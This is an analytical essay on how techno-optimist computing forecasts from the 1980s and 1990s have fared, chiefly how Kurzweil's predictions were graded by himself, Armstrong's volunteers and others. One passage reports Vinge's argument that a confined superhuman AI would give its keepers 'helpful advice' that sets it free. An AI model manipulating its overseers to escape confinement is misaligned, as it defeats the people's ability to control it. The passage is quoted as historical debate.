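# The track record of techno-optimist forecasts about computing, and their systematic errors

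## What the optimists predicted and how a forecast can fail

Techno-optimist forecasts about computing are published claims that computing will advance quickly and make people much better off. Such forecasts have appeared since the first computers, but an unusually large number came out between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s, as personal computers reached homes and the internet opened to the public. Inventors, roboticists, executives and magazine columnists predicted machines as clever as people, tiny devices that would build things atom by atom, and schools in which every child carried a networked laptop. Many of them gave dates for these predictions, and most of those dates have passed.

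Critics and researchers can therefore audit the forecasts by comparing a set of old predictions with what happened, using stated rules. An audit usually produces a hit rate, the share of graded predictions that the grader judged true. Hit rates depend heavily on who does the grading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 86 percent of his own forecasts for 2009 as correct or nearly so, while outside graders have come up with much lower figures. A single percentage also doesn't show where a forecast went wrong. A forecaster can be right about a chip and the device built around it but wrong about what happens once a billion people own the device.

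### The forecasters

Kurzweil made his name with reading machines for the blind. His two main books of forecasts from the period are *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Both rely on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price-performance of computing, or the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, grows exponentially, even through wars and recessions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explained that he first collected the data to time his own products. He thinks most inventions fail because they arrive too early or too late, rather than because the inventor could not get them to work.

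Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same sort of curve for a narrower purpose in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He estimated how many operations per second it would take to do the work of a human brain, then projected when an affordable computer would reach that speed. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of *Robot*, that intelligent machines are "paced by the growth of computing power". His dates changed as he redid the calculations. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his forecast went from about ten years, with a budget like the Apollo programme's, to 2020 or 2030. The physicist Michio Kaku reasoned similarly in *Visions* (1997). According to the review in Physics World, he assumed that computer power would double roughly every two years and concluded that by 2020 microprocessors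 would be as cheap and plentiful as scrap paper.

All three relied on extrapolation, which means extending a measured past trend into the future. So did Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) concluded from the steady improvement in computer hardware that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought no existing model of the world would hold after it.

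In *Engines of creation*, K. Eric Drexler (1986) argued that what people can do depends on what they can build, and that artificial intelligence and molecular engineering would together produce microscopic devices able to handle individual atoms. According to Fourmilab's *Radical Abundance*, a review of one of his later books, the popular media took up the idea, with some writers imagining a world economy without scarcity and gloomier ones imagining "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves.

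Other optimists focused more on networks than on intelligent machines. Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, published *Being Digital* in 1995. According to a review in Spirituality & Practice, he forecast in the book that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours on the internet than watching television. Bill Gates, then running Microsoft, published *The Road Ahead* the same year. Both men appear in Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which contains more than 4,200 statements about networks made by some 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. In one entry, Negroponte expects the real gap in society to be between old and young, not rich and poor, and calls technology "a natural force drawing people into greater world harmony".

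Negroponte also wrote a column for *Wired*, which regularly published this outlook from 1993 and predicted a long economic boom in 1997. The magazine was less uniformly optimistic than its reputation suggests. Edge's *Predicting the Present, First Five Years of Wired* (2010) includes Greg Blonder's 1995 assumption that computers would match human intelligence by 2008, and Steve Jobs's 1996 remark that people are born, live briefly and die, and that technology is not changing this much, "if at all".

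Everyone in the group believed that computing would keep improving fast for decades and that the improvement would spread to nearly everything else. They disagreed about how well this would end. Vinge described his own "rampant technological optimism", but in the same paper he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening one. He also expected automation to take over ever higher-level jobs. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would threaten the human status quo, but thought that people could constrain them with rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. Vinge replied that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, after years of its own subjective time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

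The more optimistic writers also discussed dangers. Kaku considered robot killing machines and a revival of eugenics (Kirkus Reviews, 1997). Kurzweil wrote in 1990 that computers might bring "efficient and effective totalitarian control", depending on who held them, although he expected the economics to favour open societies.

### Dates, and wording that makes a date useful

Forecasts can be made checkable in more than one way. Some give a year or a number of years. In the passage at Elon University, Gates expects the first signs of the "information highway" in the United States by the millennium, widespread effects within a decade, and almost everything in his book to be broadly available in developed countries within twenty years, or by 2015. GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025) quotes his foreword, where he guessed that in ten years readers would find his correct predictions obvious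 and his wrong ones humorous. In 1999, Kurzweil instead wrote in the present tense as if it were 2009, then did the same for 2019 and later decades, so each chapter amounts to a list of claims about a known year.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" gets a new deadline each time somebody repeats it, so Vinge gave explicit years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike most forecasters, he also described what people would see if he were wrong: hardware curves levelling off in the early 2000s, very powerful signal processing, and nothing that ever "woke up".

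The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a later book on Drexler's ideas, called the timetable for nanotechnology unpredictable and asked whether it would take ten years, fifty or a hundred. An auditor can report that the technology has not arrived yet, but has no basis for calling it late. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes timelines, which give dates for milestones, from scenarios, which describe what would follow if some condition held. Much of Drexler's case is a scenario, so the passage of time alone cannot settle it.

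Adding a date does little to make a forecast testable if the rest of the wording is vague. Negroponte wrote in 1995 that in twenty years the view from a window "may be five thousand miles and six time zones away", as recorded by Elon University, and almost no outcome could prove a statement with "may" in it wrong. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie pointed out that this is false if read literally. Read generously, it means that computing would move into phones and other small devices, which had already happened when Kurzweil spoke, since shops were selling smartphones by 2002. Armstrong and his co-authors advise graders to extract the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim before testing it. They warn that this version is often weaker than the original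 sounded, and that graders can easily pick a harsh or a kind one to suit their own preferences.

### From the chip to the classroom

Most of these forecasts have the same structure. A hardware trend gives machines a new ability, and the ability becomes a product that people use every day. Daily use then changes the economy and society for the better, but it also has side effects, which the promoters did not intend and which usually do harm. Optimists tended to give little attention to adoption, the spread of a working technology into ordinary use.

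Kurzweil's forecast of a networked classroom includes a prediction about every link. For the hardware, he predicted in 1990 that every child would have a portable computer about the size of a large book, with a screen as easy to read as paper. He expected a machine with the necessary features around 2000. As for ability, the computer would understand spoken language, run intelligent courseware and send software assistants to search the world's libraries.

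He allowed ten more years for adoption, because schools had historically been about that far behind in taking up new computers, and so expected widespread use by around 2010. The figures he later cited in his defence support his forecast about the network more strongly than his forecast about the laptop. Between 1998 and 2005, the share of instructional rooms in American public schools with internet access rose from 51 to 94 percent. The average school went from 90 instructional computers to 154, which was still far short of one per child. When Kurzweil wrote his review in 2010, only a little over a quarter of school districts had even a partial programme that gave each student a laptop.

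Optimists also forecast the benefits of computing. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 studies, though controversial, would show children learning to read and do sums as readily from software as from human teachers. He also predicted that schools would increasingly leave teachers to look after motivation, well-being and social skills. He later graded the first prediction correct and the second essentially correct. The research he cited for the first shows only that reading software helps certain pupils, such as those with attention disorders, not that it matches a teacher. Rennie asked his readers whether Kurzweil's description matched their schools.

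On side effects, Kurzweil imagined that educators would worry about pupils relying too heavily on reading software, but that children and parents would accept it anyway. His 1990 list of what pupils would send over the wireless network ended with love notes, which is about as close as he came there to discussing distraction. In *Wired* in 1995, Negroponte found it odd that parents would be upset by six hours a day on the internet but delighted by six hours of reading.

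The longer the chain of predictions, the less likely the whole forecast is to come true. Suppose a forecaster has an 80 percent chance of being right about the hardware, and the same chance at each later link (ability, adoption and benefits) provided that the earlier ones held. The chance of being right about all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. This forecaster is usually right about each step but will still be wrong more often than not about whether life improves in the way described.

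### Timing errors and consequence errors

A forecast has a timing error when the predicted thing happens, or is clearly going to happen, but not on the predicted date. If somebody wrote in 1990 that half of all schoolchildren would have laptops by 2000, and the share reached half in 2005, the timing error is five years. Events can also happen earlier than predicted. Kurzweil predicted in his 1990 book that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. Gates found both kinds of error in his own book. In a 2020 post that GeekWire covered, he wrote that he had been "too optimistic about some things", while others had come faster than he had imagined.

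In a consequence error, the technology arrives, but its effects on people, institutions or the economy differ from those predicted. Suppose the same forecaster promised that laptops would raise test scores by 20 percent, and the laptops arrived exactly on time but scores rose by 2 percent. The forecast has no timing error, but nine-tenths of the predicted benefit is missing. Waiting longer may not close that gap, whereas a timing error by definition resolves with time.

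Lateness can be measured in two ways, and the choice has large effects on long forecasts. A delay is a fixed number of years by which predictions come true late. Kurzweil's ten-year allowance for schools is a delay that he built in beforehand. A stretch factor is the time something actually took divided by the time the forecaster allowed for it. For a forecast made in year *m*, due in year *d* and fulfilled in year *a*:

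stretch factor = (*a* − *m*) / (*d* − *m*)

The 1990 laptop forecast allowed ten years but took fifteen to come true, so its stretch factor is 1.5. That one case fits either a constant delay of five years or a constant stretch factor of 1.5. If the forecaster had also predicted something for 2020, the constant delay would put it in 2025, while the constant stretch factor would turn the thirty years allowed into forty-five and put it in 2035. To correct an optimist's remaining dates, we therefore need to know which pattern the earlier ones followed.

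### Thirty years late

The words "clearly on its way" make the definition of a timing error vague, as a forecast by the British mathematician I. J. Good shows. In 1965 Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted him approvingly. The century ended without one. If historians eventually date the first such machine to 2030, it will be unclear whether Good was late or wrong.

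People who would call the forecast late can point out that he predicted the right thing when many thought it impossible, and that a reader who believed him would have had a better picture of the next hundred years than one who dismissed him. They can also point out that he allowed 35 years and the machine took 65, a stretch factor of about 1.9. Negroponte wrote in *Wired* in December 1993 that within five years more than one person in ten would wear a head-mounted computer display on buses, trains and planes. If that came true in 2028, it would also be thirty years late, but its stretch factor would be 7, and few people would call it a near miss.

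The case for calling a late forecast "wrong" is that people use forecasts to plan. A company that had planned for ultraintelligent machines in 2000 would have gone bankrupt waiting. Kurzweil's own account of why inventions fail commits him to something like this view, yet he marked a number of his 2009 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Rennie used that account to criticize him, arguing that anybody who had built a business in the 1990s on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation arriving on schedule could be in trouble. And if lateness never counts as failure, no forecast of a possible thing can fail. Getting Smart's *A Look at Kurzweil’s Edu Predictions for 2009* shows how naturally people excuse lateness. It reprints Kurzweil's classroom passage as marked up by a reader to match real schools, and its introduction assures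 readers that the next ten years will be different and the 2009 predictions will come true after all.

A grader can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how late a prediction can come true and still count, preferably in proportion to the time the forecaster allowed. Good's forecast is still hard to grade, because "more probable than not" allows nearly a one-in-two chance of a miss, and only a batch of such forecasts could show whether his odds were sensible. It also helps to ask why a forecast missed its date. If the hardware came on schedule and the predicted machine did not, the forecaster left out a step, and will probably leave it out again when using the same method to predict the next date.

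## How old predictions are graded

An auditor turns a book of forecasts into a hit rate in five steps: selecting the text, splitting it into separate statements, deciding what each one means and when it was due, grading them, and adding up the grades. Every step involves a choice, and some choices can change the hit rate by tens of percentage points. Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, is a good example because several people, including Kurzweil, have graded it.

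Stuart Armstrong organised two of the outside audits of Kurzweil's book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reported how volunteers had graded the book's claims about 2009, and in 2020 he repeated the exercise for its claims about 2019. He was also lead author of the 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, which included the book as one of five case studies, alongside the Dartmouth conference and John Searle's Chinese Room paper.

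### From a chapter to a list

It isn't always clear which sentences in a book are predictions, even when the book describes specific years in the present tense. Rennie's example in IEEE Spectrum is what Kurzweil wrote about angiogenesis inhibitors, a class of anti-tumour drugs. Kurzweil's formal discussion suggests only that they would help to reduce cancer. In a playful chapter, however, a fictional woman from the future tells him that he understated their effect and that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil answers that he wasn't willing to make that prediction. An auditor who counts the dialogue as a prediction would therefore record a spectacular miss instead of a mild claim.

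Other sentences are phrased as predictions but don't predict anything. In the chapter on 2019, Kurzweil writes that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. Anatomists had known most of this for a very long time. Armstrong kept the sentence because he included everything Kurzweil had phrased as a prediction. It drew more "cannot decide" answers than any other statement.

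The auditor then has to decide where one prediction stops and the next begins. In January 2010 Kurzweil told a critic that he had made 108 predictions for 2009. By October he was counting 147 from the same book, and Armstrong's list has 172. As Kurzweil's count rose, the share he graded as correct or nearly so fell from 94 percent (102 of 108) to 86 percent (127 of 147).

Splitting can also give credit for a hedge. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list has these as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, then wondered in the comments on Armstrong's results why they were separate. Another commenter replied that forecasters should get extra credit for saying how far a technology will spread, not just that it will exist. That would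 be reasonable if the intelligent roads had been built, but they weren't, and anybody in 1999 would have guessed that local roads would stay conventional. Kurzweil therefore gets half the credit for the passage even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

### Fixing the deadline and the reading

Armstrong published his instructions to the volunteers in a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He set the deadline at 2011 rather than 2009 because he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many claims into a ten-year format. This allows forecasts made in 1999 a stretch factor of up to 1.2 (12 years instead of ten). He also told the volunteers to judge each statement by conditions in the United States unless it named another place.

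The rest of the instructions mostly concern wording. Kurzweil's statements often use words such as "many", "most" and "routinely", and each volunteer had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by them. Armstrong told them not to give the forecaster the benefit of the doubt. His test was whether somebody who believed a prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. "Two mighty towers will fall", for example, now sounds like a prediction of the September 2001 attacks, but beforehand it could as easily have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's book.

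Volunteers also had to grade each statement separately and ignore how obvious it was, so "Computers will get faster" counts as true. Ignoring obviousness fits poorly with the profit test, because nearly everybody in 1999 already expected faster computers and believing it gave nobody an advantage.

### The results for 2009

Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself, judging five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on a Reddit page about futurology. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine returned grades. Each received the 172 statements in a different random order, so that even an unfinished list would be a fair sample, and graded them on a five-point scale (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false). They produced 531 grades in total, from ten by the least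 active volunteer to 172 by the most active.

Of these grades, 42 percent were true or weakly true, 46 percent were false or weakly false, and about 12 percent were undecided. Because the volunteer who graded every prediction had supplied almost a third of the grades, Armstrong also calculated a result for each of the nine volunteers and averaged them, which changed the overall result very little.

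A second group, recruited through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good deeds, graded more harshly. Of their 204 grades, 30 percent were true or weakly true and 57 percent were false or weakly false. They could choose which statements to grade, and they covered all but one, which Armstrong says was missing from their list. Most statements got only one grade. Their instructions omitted the rule about grading each statement separately. This may account for some of the gap, since a reader who has just rejected one sentence of a passage is likely to be less generous to the next.

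Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

### The results for 2019

The second audit was larger. Armstrong split the 2019 predictions into 105 statements and received 3,078 grades from 34 people, 24 of whom graded the whole list. This time he allowed no extra years, and he told the volunteers to ignore the pandemic, which had started by the time they graded. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely by 2019. Both claims were false in 2019 and looked true a few months later, but because of the pandemic rather than better technology.

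About half of the grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions were false and another 15 percent were weakly false. Twelve percent were true and 12 percent weakly true, for a combined hit rate of 24 percent, compared with 42 percent for his 2009 predictions. His predictions probably do get less accurate the further ahead he looks, but an unknown part of the drop is due to a stricter deadline, because the 2009 predictions had a two-year grace period and the 2019 predictions had none.

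On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue" had the best average, 1.3. The second best, at 1.4, was a prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political issue, with databases storing practically every move they made. Armstrong defended both predictions, pointing out that plenty of people in 1999 expected utopian changes that would have ended poverty, and that the privacy prediction was far from trivial.

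At the other end of the scale, five statements, all about virtual reality or simulated presence, received a 5 from everyone who graded them. They included predictions that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images through displays worn on the eyes, and that anyone could buy a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

The two best scores went to claims about society and side effects, and the five worst to claims about devices and their everyday use. It is easier to be right that an existing problem will continue than that a new product will be everywhere, so these scores don't show that Kurzweil understood society better than technology. A commenter who reviewed the predictions for both years saw a different pattern, in which Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Several of the software predictions for 2019, such as glasses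 that caption live speech, had come true only in the last few years before the deadline.

The graders disagreed a good deal. Armstrong measured this with the standard deviation of the grades for each statement, which is 0 if everybody agrees and 2 if half the graders choose "true" and half "false". An even spread over all five grades gives 1.4. The average across the 105 statements was 0.97, so a typical grade was about one step from the mean, enough to turn "weakly false" into "cannot decide". Graders disagreed most, at 1.7, about the claim that computation is everywhere, so it is rarely an issue if a student doesn't have a computer. They could reasonably differ about both "everywhere" and "rarely an issue". The second-largest disagreement, at 1.6, was about the claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories, such as hard disks. Armstrong considered that claim simply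 false and suspected that the word "fully" had caused the disagreement.

Armstrong also proposed grading the list again later. If the predictions were ten years too early, most of those for 2019 should be true in 2029. If developments took twice as long as predicted, most should be true in 2039. One reader gave the first idea a 15 percent chance and the second 25 percent, while Armstrong expected no consistent pattern. A higher score in 2039 would need careful interpretation, because most of the statements will stay true once they become true. Almost any technology forecaster's score will therefore tend to rise if graders wait long enough.

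### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil graded his 147 predictions and counted 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He used "essentially correct" mostly for predictions that came true late. He defended the label by saying that the book made predictions for decades, not single years, and that his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries, never that he was a few years early.

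Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, by passing for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose picture of the future was right. Anyone comparing their general outlooks would have to say Kurzweil's. But the two men had negotiated elaborate rules so that the bet wouldn't be settled by judging whose outlook was better.

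Lateness explains little of the dispute over the 2009 predictions. Removing all 12 "essentially correct" predictions only lowers Kurzweil's score from 86 to 78 percent. Armstrong's volunteers allowed two extra years and still arrived at 42 percent. The remaining gap must come mainly from how the graders divided the text into predictions and how they interpreted them.

Kurzweil often interprets his own predictions generously when he grades them. He predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online, and marked this correct by counting currency trading and automated share dealing, though most readers in 1999 would have thought of shopping. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on the desk and noted that a chip with several processing cores contains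 several computers. He also marked correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, but Rennie cited a 2008 market survey projecting that even by 2015 such chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest of the semiconductor market.

His grades aren't always consistent either. He marked the prediction that people would create most text by dictation as partially correct under "Computers", but marked nearly the same claim wrong under "Education". He also graded spoken translation twice, as correct in the chapter on disabilities and essentially correct in the one on communication, relying heavily both times on the same iPhone app, released in October 2009. Since one person can grade nearly the same claim differently within one document, it is no surprise that 34 strangers disagree.

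Kurzweil replied that his critics picked out a few failures and ignored his other predictions. One commentator had listed only eight of the 127 predictions, three accurate and five false. Kurzweil also accused critics of misunderstanding his words and of not knowing what was already on sale. His complaint about selection is fair against a short list of failures, and he was right to demand a full count. It does not apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers graded the whole list.

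Rennie argued that Kurzweil's clearly correct statements come attached to others that are slightly off, and that loopholes make many of them almost impossible to falsify. He wrote that Kurzweil objects to "myopic" literal readings but then defends himself with lawyerly attention to exact wording. Kurzweil's defenses support this criticism. He defends his prediction about translating telephones by arguing that "commonly" need not mean "usually", and he counts a prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as correct because some such displays existed. Part of his answer to Rennie concerned the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted and Rennie had never seen.

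### One author, many scores

The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest score. In 2022 he graded several well-known futurists, most of them chosen from a list on Wikipedia. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 percent figure in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared and arrived at 7 percent.

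| Grader | Statements | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | Correct, or expected within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | Correct, or expected within a few years | 86% |
| Armstrong's own volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171, for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
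| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105, for 2019 | True or weakly true in 2019 | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | Luu's own judgement | 7% |

Luu's figure comes from a different list of predictions, so it doesn't directly contradict the others. People who compile famous predictions are likely to pick the striking ones and leave out ones like "keyboards are still used", a prediction that raises Kurzweil's score when every sentence is graded. A list of bold claims will therefore normally have a lower hit rate than the complete text it came from.

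Luu gave Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. For Kaku, he read *Visions* from the beginning to somewhere in the middle, to avoid cherry-picking, and skipped every prediction that something "may" happen. He noted that Kaku would score 6 percent if one prediction got full credit instead of half, which implies that Kaku's whole score came from that prediction, out of only about seventeen. Luu found John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler mostly too vague to score. This shows a general weakness of hit rates, since a forecaster can avoid a score as low as 7 percent by being vague.

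A single prediction shows the effect of the rules most clearly. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 students of all ages would typically have their own computer, a thin, tablet-like device that weighed under a pound and had a very sharp screen suitable for reading.

Kurzweil marked the prediction essentially correct. He cited a survey in which 97 percent of undergraduates owned a computer, noted that smartphones weigh less than a pound, and said that the new iPad, at a pound and a half, would soon be lighter. Under his rule, the prediction counts as one hit out of one, or 100 percent.

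If every part of the prediction has to be true, it scores zero out of one, because students did not typically own tablets weighing under a pound in 2009 or 2011.

A third evaluator splits the sentence into four claims: students have their own computers, the computers are thin tablets, they weigh under a pound, and the screens are good enough to read from. If the evaluator accepts only the first and last, the prediction scores 50 percent. If the evaluator also takes "of all ages" literally and doubts that most seven-year-olds had their own computers, the score falls to 25 percent.

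In his trial, Armstrong graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions and found half of them true to some extent. A reader who graded the same ten put the figure at 10 to 20 percent. Several of the predictions were short passages rather than single sentences, and the reader explained that Armstrong gave "weakly true" when most of a passage was right, whereas the reader wanted every part to be basically right. The reader added that Kurzweil would have done better if graded sentence by sentence. Armstrong replied that he had been convinced he was grading too harshly.

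The strict rule is the most useful for deciding how far to trust a forecaster's next detailed scenario, because a planner needs the parts to come true together. A publisher who prepared in 1999 for school tablets weighing one pound would have gained little from a prediction that was half right. Splitting is better for finding out which kinds of claim a forecaster gets right, and the generous rule works poorly for both purposes.

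### Statements that stand or fall together

Many of the 147 predictions also overlap. Kurzweil marked as correct four statements that all said, in slightly different words, that people would receive books, music and other digital goods over a wireless network. One appears under "Computers", two under "Communication" and one under "Business and Economics". A commenter on Armstrong's results gave an extreme example in which somebody makes a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them come true or fail together.

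Repetition makes a score less reliable, though it doesn't by itself raise or lower it. If Armstrong's 172 statements were independent, the standard error of a 42 percent hit rate would be the square root of 0.42 × 0.58 / 172, or a little under 4 percentage points. If they came in groups of four that were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 43 independent results and the standard error would be about 7.5 points. Nobody has measured how strongly the statements depend on one another, so the true uncertainty is unknown, but it is larger than it would be for 172 independent statements.

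Dependence between predictions does bias the score if the grader counts successes and failures differently. Another commenter imagined four statements, the last three of which require the first. The forecaster can claim four hits if the first is true but may prefer to count only one mistake if it is false, while an auditor with a fixed list will record four mistakes. Kurzweil's grades include a small example. He marked his claim that virtually all communication is digital and encrypted as partially correct, but marked the rest of the same sentence, which says that government authorities can get the keys, as fully "correct".

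### Whether the volunteers were fair

Kurzweil's supporters can object that the volunteers didn't know enough. People who have never heard of a product will mark a prediction of it false, and this error only works against the forecaster. For example, the reader who regraded Armstrong's ten predictions nearly rejected one out of ignorance, and changed the grade after following a link to a news article.

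But ignorance would have to be very widespread for the figure of 86 percent to be right. If every statement the first group left undecided was true, 42 percent would rise only to 54. To reach 86, the volunteers must also have been wrong about roughly 70 percent of the statements they called false. In most of the disputed cases that Kurzweil discusses at length, both sides know about the same products but disagree about what "common" means. A commenter suggested testing for ignorance directly by showing graders Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many change their minds.

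Bias is harder to rule out. The volunteers chose to take part, and they came from communities with strong opinions about Kurzweil's subject. Some commenters suspected them of defensive pessimism, the habit of expecting little to avoid disappointment or embarrassment. But visitors to a futurology forum could just as easily be biased in favor of futurists. Neither audit measured the graders' sympathies. However, every outside grader, from Armstrong in his trial to Luu, gave Kurzweil a much lower score than he gave himself, and he had far more at stake in the result than they did.

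Before the second audit, a reader warned that somebody was bound to use the scale backwards, taking 5 to mean "very true". Graders unanimously rated five statements "false", so nobody who graded those statements, including the 24 people who completed the list, made that careless mistake.

### Easy predictions and the missing chance rate

Forecasters can raise their hit rates by adding safe predictions. Armstrong's rules ignore difficulty, so "the underclass continues" counts as much as "most phone calls are three-dimensional". In Luu's results, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, chiefly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. This takes real skill, but a different skill from foreseeing a new technology.

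Hindsight makes it hard to judge how difficult a prediction was. Admirers often praise Kurzweil for writing in 1990 that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie pointed out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals for Minitel, a national online service that let them look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's prediction, which now looks visionary, partly described what already existed in France. Hindsight can just as easily make a prediction look too obvious. The privacy prediction for 2019 seems obvious today but was not in 1999.

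Nobody can say what score Kurzweil would have got by chance. Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent was much better than chance, because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions. When a commenter asked how to calculate the chance rate, the answer was that the comparison was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate. Nearly all random statements about the future would be false, so doing better than them proves very little.

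A more useful baseline is what an ordinary informed person would have expected. Suppose such a person would have thought half the statements on a list 95 percent likely and the other half 10 percent likely. If those odds were sound, a forecaster with no special insight who asserted every statement would score 52.5 percent on average. With three bold statements for every safe one, the average would drop to about 31 percent. Kurzweil's 42 percent could therefore be impressive or mediocre, depending on his mix of safe and bold predictions, which neither audit measured.

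Commenters on both of Armstrong's posts looked for a substitute. One, on the post describing the method, proposed using Joseph McMoneagle's predictions as a control group. McMoneagle claimed to see the future by "remote viewing", a supposed psychic ability, and his 1998 book has dated claims specific enough for the five-point scale, including a standard computer memory of 128 megabytes in 2008 and a cure for most cancers by the same year. Another suggestion was to show non-experts a new set of Kurzweil's predictions, ask which they agreed with, and compare the results after ten years. This wouldn't test the ability to think of predictions, which is harder than agreeing with them, but it would separate the obvious claims from the surprising ones before anyone knew the answers. One commenter had done something similar as a high-school student, reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* when it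 came out and noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right.

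## Extending hardware trends

Hardware has the best data of anything techno-optimists forecast. Anyone can look up the price and speed of past computers and extend the trend. Kurzweil's main hardware forecast gave a speed, a price and a year, so we can work out how far he missed and why.

### Moore's law and accelerating returns

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Moore's law therefore describes how many transistors manufacturers can fit on a chip, not the chip's speed or price.

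Kurzweil preferred to track price-performance. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 well-known calculators and computers, beginning with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. The chart covers electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits, the only one of the five technologies to which Moore's law applies.

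Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate of computing's price-performance was itself growing exponentially. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but his points curved upwards. By his count, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

His explanation is feedback, which he set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that people add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to that power. Knowledge then grows at an ordinary exponential rate. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge itself rises every year.

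If *P*₀ is the starting price-performance and *D* the starting doubling time in years, the two kinds of growth after *t* years are:

simple exponential: *P* = *P*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

accelerating exponential: *P* = *P*₀ × 2^((e^(*ct*) − 1)/(*cD*))

Here *c* is the rate at which the growth rate rises, and as it approaches zero, the second formula approaches the first. The constants Kurzweil fitted to his data imply a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and a growth rate that rises by about 1.2 percent a year. Over the next twenty years, the simple formula multiplies price-performance by roughly 100,000 and the accelerating one by roughly 450,000. After fifty years, the two results differ by a factor of about 50,000.

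The doubling time matters more than the acceleration in a twenty-year forecast. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in twenty years, while one that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold.

The feedback model also leaves out anything that might make progress harder. It assumes that a given proportional increase in computing always speeds up the growth of knowledge by the same proportion, and it has no term for heat or the size of atoms.

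### Twenty million billion calculations a second

Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book that by 2019 a cheap computer would match the human brain's computing speed. He estimated that speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This audit covers only whether such a computer went on sale, not whether it would be intelligent.

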